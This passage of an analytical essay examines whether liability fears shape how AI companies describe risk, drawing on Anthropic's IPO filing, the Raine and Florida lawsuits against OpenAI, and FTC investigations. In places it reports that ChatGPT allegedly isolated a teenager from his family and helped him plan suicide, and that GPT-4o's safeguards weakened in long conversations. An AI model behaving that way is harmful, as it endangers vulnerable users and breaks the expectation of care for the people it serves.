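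Chakravorti, a business dean at Tufts University, accepts that Anthropic covered catastrophic risk, job losses, rogue agents and concentrated power, but objects that each appears only as a possible harm to Anthropic. He wants the company to file a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", about the harms to everyone else. This would be less unusual for Anthropic than for an ordinary company because it is a public benefit corporation, which must weigh the interests of the people it affects against those of its shareholders.

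The wording often supports Chakravorti's view. Anthropic told investors that its models might develop too quickly for adequate safety measures, which could lead to safety incidents, regulation or reputational harm and "could adversely affect our business". It also warned that an accident caused by another company's AI could provoke a public backlash that hurts Anthropic. Chakravorti also found that the company mentioned overreliance on AI once, in passing, and never mentioned deskilling, in which people lose abilities because they rely on a machine.

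Some of his argument is weaker. He compared the prospectus with a register of 103 AI risks that he built with Oxfam. His examples of what Anthropic left out include a person in the Netherlands whom a fraud algorithm wrongly flagged and a Kenyan worker who labelled toxic content. Those harms came from other organisations' systems, so there is little reason to expect them in Anthropic's prospectus. The company also did not describe every danger purely as a harm to itself. Nolan quotes a passage in which it wrote that AI could concentrate power and wealth in ways that "erode trust, harm society, and destabilize the geopolitical order".

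Still, his main observation is sound, and fear of lawsuits explains little of it. The SEC asks companies what could harm an investment, and Anthropic mostly answered that. It left other material out because the question was narrow, as did OpenAI, also responding to a narrow question, in its letter to the White House about burdensome rules.

### Did the law make Anthropic candid?

Before the filing, The State of AI argued that for five years existential risk had been "an unusually cheap thing for Anthropic to discuss", because it set the company apart from competitors. It argued that a prospectus would change that, since officers and directors would sign it and large banks would underwrite the offering. Brian Mulberry, a strategist at Zacks Investment Research, made a similar point to Ortutay in more positive terms, saying that listing on a US exchange requires a company to outline its risks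 "in a very clear way".

Successive versions of the S-1 support this view. Journalists had seen a version of the prospectus by 29 September, when The Straits Times reported the phrase "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The phrase was still in the public version four weeks later, although lawyers and bankers had presumably read every line in the meantime.

Anthropic then filed *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 2 November. Its main purpose was to add third-quarter results, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic also added a warning that it "may imminently meet" a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety rules it sets for itself. The threshold is for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". In a further amendment on 10 November, Anthropic said it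 had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

Within about two weeks, Anthropic replaced the October text with wording that described an imminent possibility, and then with wording that described a fact. Companies make such changes when they worry about describing something as hypothetical after it has happened. Consultation submissions aren't under this pressure, and nobody amends a letter to the White House because a risk has grown. The new wording may also have appealed to Anthropic because "dramatically accelerated progress", which is a warning in a safety policy, sounds rather like good news to a prospective investor.

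Draft securities filings may offer a better test. Under SEC policy, a company that starts with a confidential submission has to publish its earlier drafts at least 15 days before it begins marketing the shares. Researchers can then compare versions line by line, which they can't do with consultation submissions. They still won't see what lawyers cut before the first draft went to the SEC.

### Length and candour

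The risk section of Anthropic's filing fills 93 of the 335 pages, or 28%. Mills counts 69,800 words in it, compared with 15,600 in the S-1 that Meta, then called Facebook, filed before its 2012 share sale. The section's length doesn't necessarily show how dangerous Anthropic thinks its products are.

Most of Anthropic's risk section would be there even if AI were safe. Quantinuum, a quantum-computing company, has a risk section of 50,400 words, although quantum computers are not widely feared as a threat to human survival. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, noted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. Anthropic's include losing key staff, depending on a few big customers and renting too many computers. Mowshowitz, who read far more of the section than most people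 will, called S-1s mostly repetitive boilerplate.

### SpaceX and the same law

SpaceX is the natural comparison because it now owns xAI and had to meet the same disclosure rules when it filed to go public. Musk's estimate of the probability of doom is also close to Amodei's. If securities law alone determined how much a company writes about catastrophe, the two filings should be fairly similar on that subject.

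The filings differ at least in scale. Ortutay counts 38 pages of risk factors in SpaceX's filing of more than 250 pages, which is at most about 15% of it. SpaceX also has more kinds of accident to warn about, since it launches rockets. Mills calls Anthropic the first company in modern history to go to "such existential extremes" in its risk factors. If she is right, SpaceX didn't go as far, even though its chief executive has said for years that AI could kill everyone.

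One innocent explanation is materiality, or how much a risk matters to investors. AI is Anthropic's whole business, while SpaceX also earns money from launches and satellite internet, so a disaster confined to AI would hurt SpaceX's investors less. Another is habit, since the Future of Life Institute had already found the same contrast between Anthropic's and xAI's other communications. Each company seems to have kept its usual manner in a document with far greater legal exposure. That would count against the prediction that a document's legal form determines how much companies soften their language, although Anthropic did write more plainly about extinction to investors than it had to the White House.

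OpenAI plans to sell shares in 2027, and its lawyers will have to decide whether to follow Anthropic in warning investors about existential risk. Law360 described Anthropic's warning as setting the stage for other AI companies' offerings. It also gives OpenAI's lawyers an example of how to word what Semafor in September called "a doozy of a risk factor". If OpenAI published a milder document, an investor who later sued could point out that a direct competitor with similar products had thought the risk worth mentioning. OpenAI's lawyers may copy the warning to guard against such a lawsuit, so its inclusion would tell readers little about OpenAI's own view of the risk.

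### Annual reports at the largest companies

Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta have written about AI in their 10-Ks for much longer and less dramatically. Microsoft told investors in 2018 that "AI algorithms may be flawed" and that data could be biased. Alphabet wrote in its report for the same year that products using AI could raise ethical, technological and legal challenges, which might damage its brands, and it used much the same sentence in its report for 2023. Meta's report for 2023 covered harmful content, bias, inaccuracy and privacy.

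Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, signed the May 2023 statement on extinction alongside Hassabis. Neither Alphabet nor Microsoft listed extinction among its risk factors for that year. Both were subject to the securities laws that are said to have made Anthropic candid, and the statutory safe harbour gave them a legal reason to add warnings. They could have mentioned catastrophe with little legal risk. Perhaps their lawyers judged that catastrophe wasn't a material risk for companies that make most of their money from advertising, software and cloud computing, or perhaps nobody proposed mentioning it.

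Among ordinary companies, disclosures of AI risk have become much more common but contain little detail. In *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025) used keyword searches and closer reading to examine more than 30,000 10-Ks from over 7,000 companies. The share of companies that mentioned an AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024.

Companies cited legal and competitive risks most often. They worried that new rules would cost them money, or that a rival would adopt AI faster. Mentions of cyberattacks, fraud and the technical limits of AI systems also grew, but many disclosures were generic or lacked detail about what the company was doing to reduce the risk.

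The rise fits the finding that companies add warnings as their legal exposure grows, since regulators and investors were paying much more attention to AI by 2024. ChatGPT's release in late 2022 explains it equally well, because companies that started using AI had new risks to report. New risks don't explain the generic wording as well, since a company that had carefully studied its own use of AI would presumably have something specific to write. The wording looks more like lawyers borrowing from one another's filings, which protects a company somewhat with little effort but provides investors with almost no information.

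## Lawsuits, investigations and first-hand accounts involving AI companies

Plaintiffs have begun to quote executives and safety reports as proof that an AI company knew of a danger, which is what the liability explanation supposes companies fear. By August 2026 OpenAI faced a dozen lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to wrongful death, mental distress or a public nuisance, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*. Two of the complaints show which statements plaintiffs quote and where they find them.

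Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. He had confided in ChatGPT for months, and his parents allege that it drew him away from his family and helped him plan his death. That October, their lawyers at Edelson PC filed an amended complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI*, whose claims include design defect, failure to warn and negligence.

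Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its CEO, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. His complaint, *Office of the Attorney General, State of Florida v. OpenAI Global* (2026), makes ten claims, four of them under the state's consumer-protection law, and seeks to hold Altman personally liable. According to the Associated Press' *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI knowingly released ChatGPT and marketed it aggressively while concealing serious risks.

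### The statements plaintiffs quote

| Statement by OpenAI or Altman | Where it first appeared | Suit | What the plaintiffs use it to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI could wipe people out while pursuing some other goal | Altman's personal blog, 2015 | Florida | Altman knew of the danger before OpenAI existed |
| AI will probably "lead to the end of the world" | Interview, 2015 | Florida | He was cavalier about it |
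| The model may give "advice on committing crimes" | GPT-4 technical report, 2023 | Florida | OpenAI knew its product could help criminals |
| Safety is "core to our mission" | Company website | Florida | OpenAI misled consumers |
| ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default" | Company post on LinkedIn | Florida | OpenAI committed fraud |
| OpenAI learns safety by releasing systems while the stakes are "relatively low" | TED talk, April 2025 | Both | Altman put products ahead of safety |
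| ChatGPT will stop rather than give some harmful answers | Court hearing in a copyright case, June 2025 | Raine | OpenAI could have ended Adam's conversations |
| GPT-4o did much worse on self-harm in longer test conversations | GPT-5 safety report, August 2025 | Raine | OpenAI had tested GPT-4o badly |
| Safety training may "degrade" in long conversations | Company blog, August 2025 | Raine | OpenAI knew of the defect |
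| About 1,500 people a week probably discuss suicide with ChatGPT and still die | Altman's interview with Tucker Carlson, September 2025 | Raine | OpenAI knew how large the problem was |

Neither suit draws on a consultation submission for this evidence. Florida's complaint cites none anywhere, and the Raines' lawyers quote none in their sections on OpenAI's safety testing, its rules for ChatGPT and its response to the lawsuit. Florida doesn't quote Altman's testimony to Congress either. It takes his remarks about AI-designed pathogens from a Fox News article published the day he testified to the Senate.

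OpenAI's 2023 answer to the British government discussed catastrophic risks and superintelligence, but when Florida wanted evidence that the company took extinction seriously, it chose a 2015 blog post and an interview instead. Plaintiffs' lawyers seem to prefer vivid statements by a famous executive to sober ones by his policy department. A defender of the liability explanation could reply that plaintiffs ignore submissions because company lawyers have already removed anything worth quoting. That may be true of OpenAI's March 2025 letter to the White House, but it isn't true of the 2023 answer.

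Tech Justice Law Project's wrongful-death case *Carrier v. OpenAI* (2026) and its *Lines v. OpenAI* (2026) each include two failure-to-warn claims against the company, one under strict product liability and one under negligence. Both name Altman as a defendant. *Lines* also includes a claim of negligent undertaking, which generally means that a defendant took on the job of protecting someone and did it carelessly. These two complaints are a small sample, and new suits are still being filed.

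### Which of them hurt

On the day the Raine family sued OpenAI, the company published a blog post about people in crisis. It said that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" in long ones. The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported this statement in its coverage of the suit. The family's lawyers included the passage in their amended complaint under a heading that begins "OpenAI Now Admits". They argue that people normally use ChatGPT for long conversations, so the company had conceded a flaw in ordinary use.

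The post doesn't establish when OpenAI found the flaw. The company wrote that it had learned about it "over time", and the lawyers allow that it found the problem either while testing GPT-4o, the model Adam used, or in the months after release. The timing matters for the failure-to-warn claim because OpenAI couldn't have warned Adam about something it learned after he died.

This episode complicates both sides of the argument. It shows that the first mechanism, in which a plaintiff uses a company's frank words as an admission, does operate. But OpenAI published such words at about the worst possible moment. Even if nobody at the company had yet seen the complaint, any lawyer who read the post would have known that a sentence about failing safeguards would interest plaintiffs.

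The lawyers got more precise evidence from the safety report. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-4o scored 100% on self-harm instructions when testers sent it a single message. The score fell to 73.5% in conversations with several rounds, so the model failed more than a quarter of the time. A general warning about AI could not replace this evidence of a measured failure in the product Adam used. OpenAI published the figures in August 2025, before California required such reports.

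An executive's extinction warnings help Florida less, because nobody has suffered that harm, but the state still uses them in its product-liability complaint. It argues that ChatGPT's design is defective because its dangers outweigh its benefits. It includes "the extinction of humanity" among those dangers and says the defendants themselves foresee it. The state doesn't rely on that danger alone, and in the next paragraph it turns to what it calls more immediate dangers, such as advice about self-harm and violence.

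OpenAI could also object on technical grounds to the 2015 statements being used against it, because Altman made them before the company existed and so wasn't speaking as its employee. They are still his own words, so they could be used against him as a defendant.

OpenAI's reassurances help Florida's case more than the company's warnings do. The state's fraud claim rests on OpenAI's statement about keeping teenagers safe, and a warning couldn't support that claim because it would disclose the danger. Florida also cites OpenAI's pledge to give 20% of its computing power to a team working on the risk that AI might disempower or kill humanity, and alleges that the team got 1% to 2%. The warning about that risk hurts OpenAI mainly because the company allegedly did so little to address it.

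The Raines' lawyers come closest to quoting a formal filing when they cite a copyright hearing, and what OpenAI said there was also reassuring. It had explained to a federal court in New York how it trains ChatGPT to refuse dangerous requests, such as requests for instructions on making poison. The lawyers argued, in effect, that a company able to do that could have stopped the conversations with Adam.

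The family also accuses OpenAI of hiding the problem with long conversations from "its customers, the public, and regulators". They don't identify a document in which OpenAI should have told regulators, but the accusation shows how silence can create legal risk too. If OpenAI had described the flaw in a letter to officials, the family would have had another admission to cite, but OpenAI could have used the letter to answer the charge of concealment.

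Florida's use of the GPT-4 report suggests that the answer might not have helped much. OpenAI warned in that report that the model could give advice on committing crimes. Florida treats the warning as proof that OpenAI knew of the risk, but still accuses the company of failing to warn, presumably because few ChatGPT users read technical reports. That knowledge could also expose OpenAI to fines. Florida's consumer law allows a penalty of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and "wilful" includes conduct that a company should have known was unfair or deceptive.

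### How OpenAI answered, and what judges have decided

OpenAI filed its answer to the Raines' lawsuit in November 2025. It denied causing Adam's death and argued that he had misused ChatGPT and broken its terms of use, which require parental consent for users under 18. It said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. As part of its defence, OpenAI also argued that it had warned users, citing a help page that tells them not to rely on the chatbot's answers without checking them.

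Court decisions are better evidence of how much a statement matters than quotations in complaints, which no judge has to approve. In one of the few decided cases against OpenAI, Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, sued for defamation after ChatGPT generated a false accusation that he had embezzled money. A state judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because the company had warned users that ChatGPT could be wrong, so a reasonable reader wouldn't have taken its answer as fact. Those warnings had reached the person who read the false statement, but a letter to the White House would not have.

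The same week, a federal judge in Florida ruled the other way in a case involving a different company, Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots. A mother had sued Character.AI and Google after her 14-year-old son's suicide. The judge let most of her claims proceed, and the companies agreed to settle in January 2026. Her complaint quoted one of Character.AI's founders, who had told an interviewer that large companies saw "too much brand risk" in launching anything fun. He was explaining why Google had held back a chatbot, and he cited reputation rather than lawsuits.

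Lawyers disagree about how much plaintiffs will need a company's own statements. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts probably won't hold AI makers strictly liable if they consider AI socially useful. Plaintiffs would then have to prove negligence, which would make evidence of what the company knew more important. Anat Lior of Drexel University pointed out that courts can sometimes infer fault from the event itself, as when a driverless car runs a red light. Plaintiffs in such cases would have little need for an executive's old interviews.

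The Raines filed their suit, widely regarded as the first wrongful-death case against OpenAI, five months after the company sent its mild submission to the White House. OpenAI's lawyers could have anticipated such cases, since the suit against Character.AI dates from October 2024. But they would have been guarding against possible losses rather than reacting to any the company had already suffered.

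### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

The FTC opened a consumer-protection investigation of OpenAI in July 2023. In June 2026, days after OpenAI filed for a share sale, several states opened an investigation into possible harm to its users (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*). By August, more than a dozen state attorneys general had asked the company to preserve documents about a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

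The FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October, a spokesperson confirmed to CBS News. The outlet's article, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, reports that the new investigation began that summer. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026), citing mostly an unnamed source, reports that each demand is more than 50 pages long and seeks documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. It describes the legal theory as being that the companies may have harmed consumers through unfair or deceptive conduct.

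The marketing materials and privacy policies show what the companies promised, and the incident records show how their systems behaved, so investigators can compare the two. That comparison would cause trouble for a company that had promised too much, but little for one that had exaggerated the danger. Curi's list doesn't mention letters to governments. The FTC could still ask for them, but they would be an unlikely place to find evidence that consumers were deceived.

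The FTC can also demand internal incident reports, so mild wording in public documents protects a company no better in an FTC investigation than it does against discovery in a lawsuit.

Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October. A spokesperson said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, but didn't name them. The companies have said little in response. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* that OpenAI said it "will engage constructively with the FTC". Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to the design of its models.

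It is unclear whether this threat is legal or political. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which had just accused Anthropic of "fraudulent" use of government systems and ordered AI companies to report incidents immediately. Curi thought the focus on Anthropic appeared to confirm the company's warning to investors about disproportionate scrutiny. That may be right, but OpenAI received the same kind of subpoena on the same day, which would be surprising if the aim were to punish Anthropic for its opinions.

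The 2026 investigation started more than a year after the companies wrote their Action Plan submissions, so it can't have influenced them. The 2023 investigation could have made OpenAI's lawyers more careful. The 2026 investigation could still influence the next submissions. An order to report incidents immediately makes it riskier for a company to omit them from what it tells officials, and a consumer-protection case makes it riskier to reassure officials.

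### What insiders have described

Direct evidence of motive would answer this question better than any comparison of documents. It could be a policy employee's account of a lawyer deleting a paragraph about catastrophe, or a court exhibit containing the deleted paragraph. Several insiders have described how AI companies control what people write, but they give reasons other than fear of liability, or no reason at all.

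Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on preparing for advanced AI, resigned in October 2024. He wrote that the company had become so prominent, and reviewed its output "from so many different angles", that he found it hard to publish on every subject he cared about. He thought some limits on publishing were reasonable and had helped write them. He was describing research papers and didn't single out legal risk, though lawyers may well have been among the reviewers.

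An account from OpenAI's economists is more specific about the motive. WIRED reported in December 2025 that Tom Cunningham had left after telling colleagues that the company's economic research was turning into advocacy. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, then told staff that the company should build solutions to hard problems as well as publish about them, because it was itself releasing AI into the world. Although Kwon is a former general counsel and knows how lawyers think about such papers, his argument was about the company's role and how people would judge it.

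OpenAI has also used legal documents to keep people quiet. In May 2024 Vox revealed that departing employees had to promise never to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. Altman apologised, and OpenAI released former staff from the promise. The terms covered all criticism, which suggests concern for the company's reputation more than for any particular lawsuit. The next month, current and former employees of AI companies wrote in an open letter, which Florida quotes, that the companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". Those incentives give companies a reason other than fear of being sued to tell governments less.

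The Florida Attorney General repeats two further stories, both from a New Yorker investigation published in April 2026. In the first, Altman told a colleague in 2023 that OpenAI's lawyers had said a new model didn't need a safety review. When somebody checked with the general counsel, he replied that he was "confused where sam got that impression". If the story is accurate, Altman cited legal advice that the general counsel didn't recognise, which suggests that second-hand accounts of what lawyers want may be unreliable.

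The second story concerns Chris Lehane, who later signed OpenAI's submissions to the White House. Lehane was managing crisis communications for Altman when the board fired him in November 2023. He described Altman's opponents as "effective altruists", a movement in which many people worry about AI catastrophe. Florida adds in its complaint that these people believed in protecting humanity at the expense of AI. Florida is a hostile source and is summarising a magazine article. Still, if Lehane saw people who worried about catastrophe as his client's adversaries, fear of liability isn't needed to explain why he wrote so little about catastrophe in the submissions.

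The most revealing exhibit came from Musk's suit against OpenAI, where lawyers made Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, read parts of his private diary to the jury in 2026. In 2017 OpenAI's executives were discussing whether to make it a for-profit company, and one diary passage that Florida quotes reads "cannot say we are committed to the non-profit". Brockman was deciding what OpenAI could truthfully say, but about its corporate structure, not AI risk, and he was worried about making a promise that the company might break.

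None of these accounts links legal liability to the wording of a consultation submission. In published advice, Cooley's lawyers tell companies to be consistent and avoid claims that people can test, and Coxon, the former Anthropic researcher, said his colleagues wanted to sound sensible, but neither makes that link. This is weaker evidence against the liability explanation than it looks. Legal privilege usually belongs to the company, so a former employee can't freely describe what its lawyers advised. People who resign over safety also tend to write about models and tests, and might not think an edit to a policy letter is worth mentioning.

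### Lobbying over liability

AI companies' lobbying shows that they do care about liability. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required developers of the most expensive models to follow written safety plans and allowed the state's attorney general to sue a developer whose violation led to a catastrophe. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. In OpenAI's letter, Kwon argued mainly that the bill would slow innovation and that the federal government should regulate the most advanced models.

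Anthropic instead asked legislators to remove most of the state's power to punish a company before any harm had occurred and to rely on liability afterwards. A court would consider the quality of the company's safety plan when deciding whether it had taken reasonable care. After the legislature made some of the changes, Amodei told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. A company that greatly feared lawsuits would be unlikely to propose making them the main penalty, though the proposal would also have spared Anthropic a good deal of regulation.

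OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed again in 2026 over an Illinois bill, SB 3444, which OpenAI supported and Anthropic opposed. The bill would shield developers of advanced models from liability for the largest disasters if they hadn't caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published safety reports. A company that wanted this protection would therefore have a reason to publish more about risk.

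This record gives the liability explanation some support. OpenAI has tried harder than Anthropic to limit its liability and has written less about danger to the US government, as we would expect if fear of lawsuits made companies soften what they say. But the comparison covers only two companies, and a general dislike of regulation could explain both OpenAI's lobbying and its mild letters. Anthropic has for years presented itself as the company that takes danger seriously, which could also explain why it has tried less to limit its liability and written more about danger.

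There is a more basic problem with inferring motive from lobbying, which is that nearly every company would like to face fewer lawsuits. Suppose we start out thinking there is a 30% chance that lawyers cut warnings from a company's submission. Suppose also that 90% of companies whose lawyers do this lobby to limit liability, and that 80% of the others do too. When we learn that the company has lobbied, our estimate should become

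(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.8) ≈ 33%.

The numbers are invented, but the small change doesn't depend much on them. Lobbying is nearly as common among companies whose lawyers don't edit submissions as among those whose lawyers do, so it is weak evidence of who edited a particular letter.

Lobbying for protection from liability can even reduce a company's need to edit its letters, because a company that wins this protection has less reason to worry about what they contain. A company that lobbies openly also isn't hiding its concern about liability. A draft in which a lawyer had struck out a warning and written "litigation risk" beside it would be far stronger evidence, because a lawyer would rarely write that note unless they had cut the warning for that reason.
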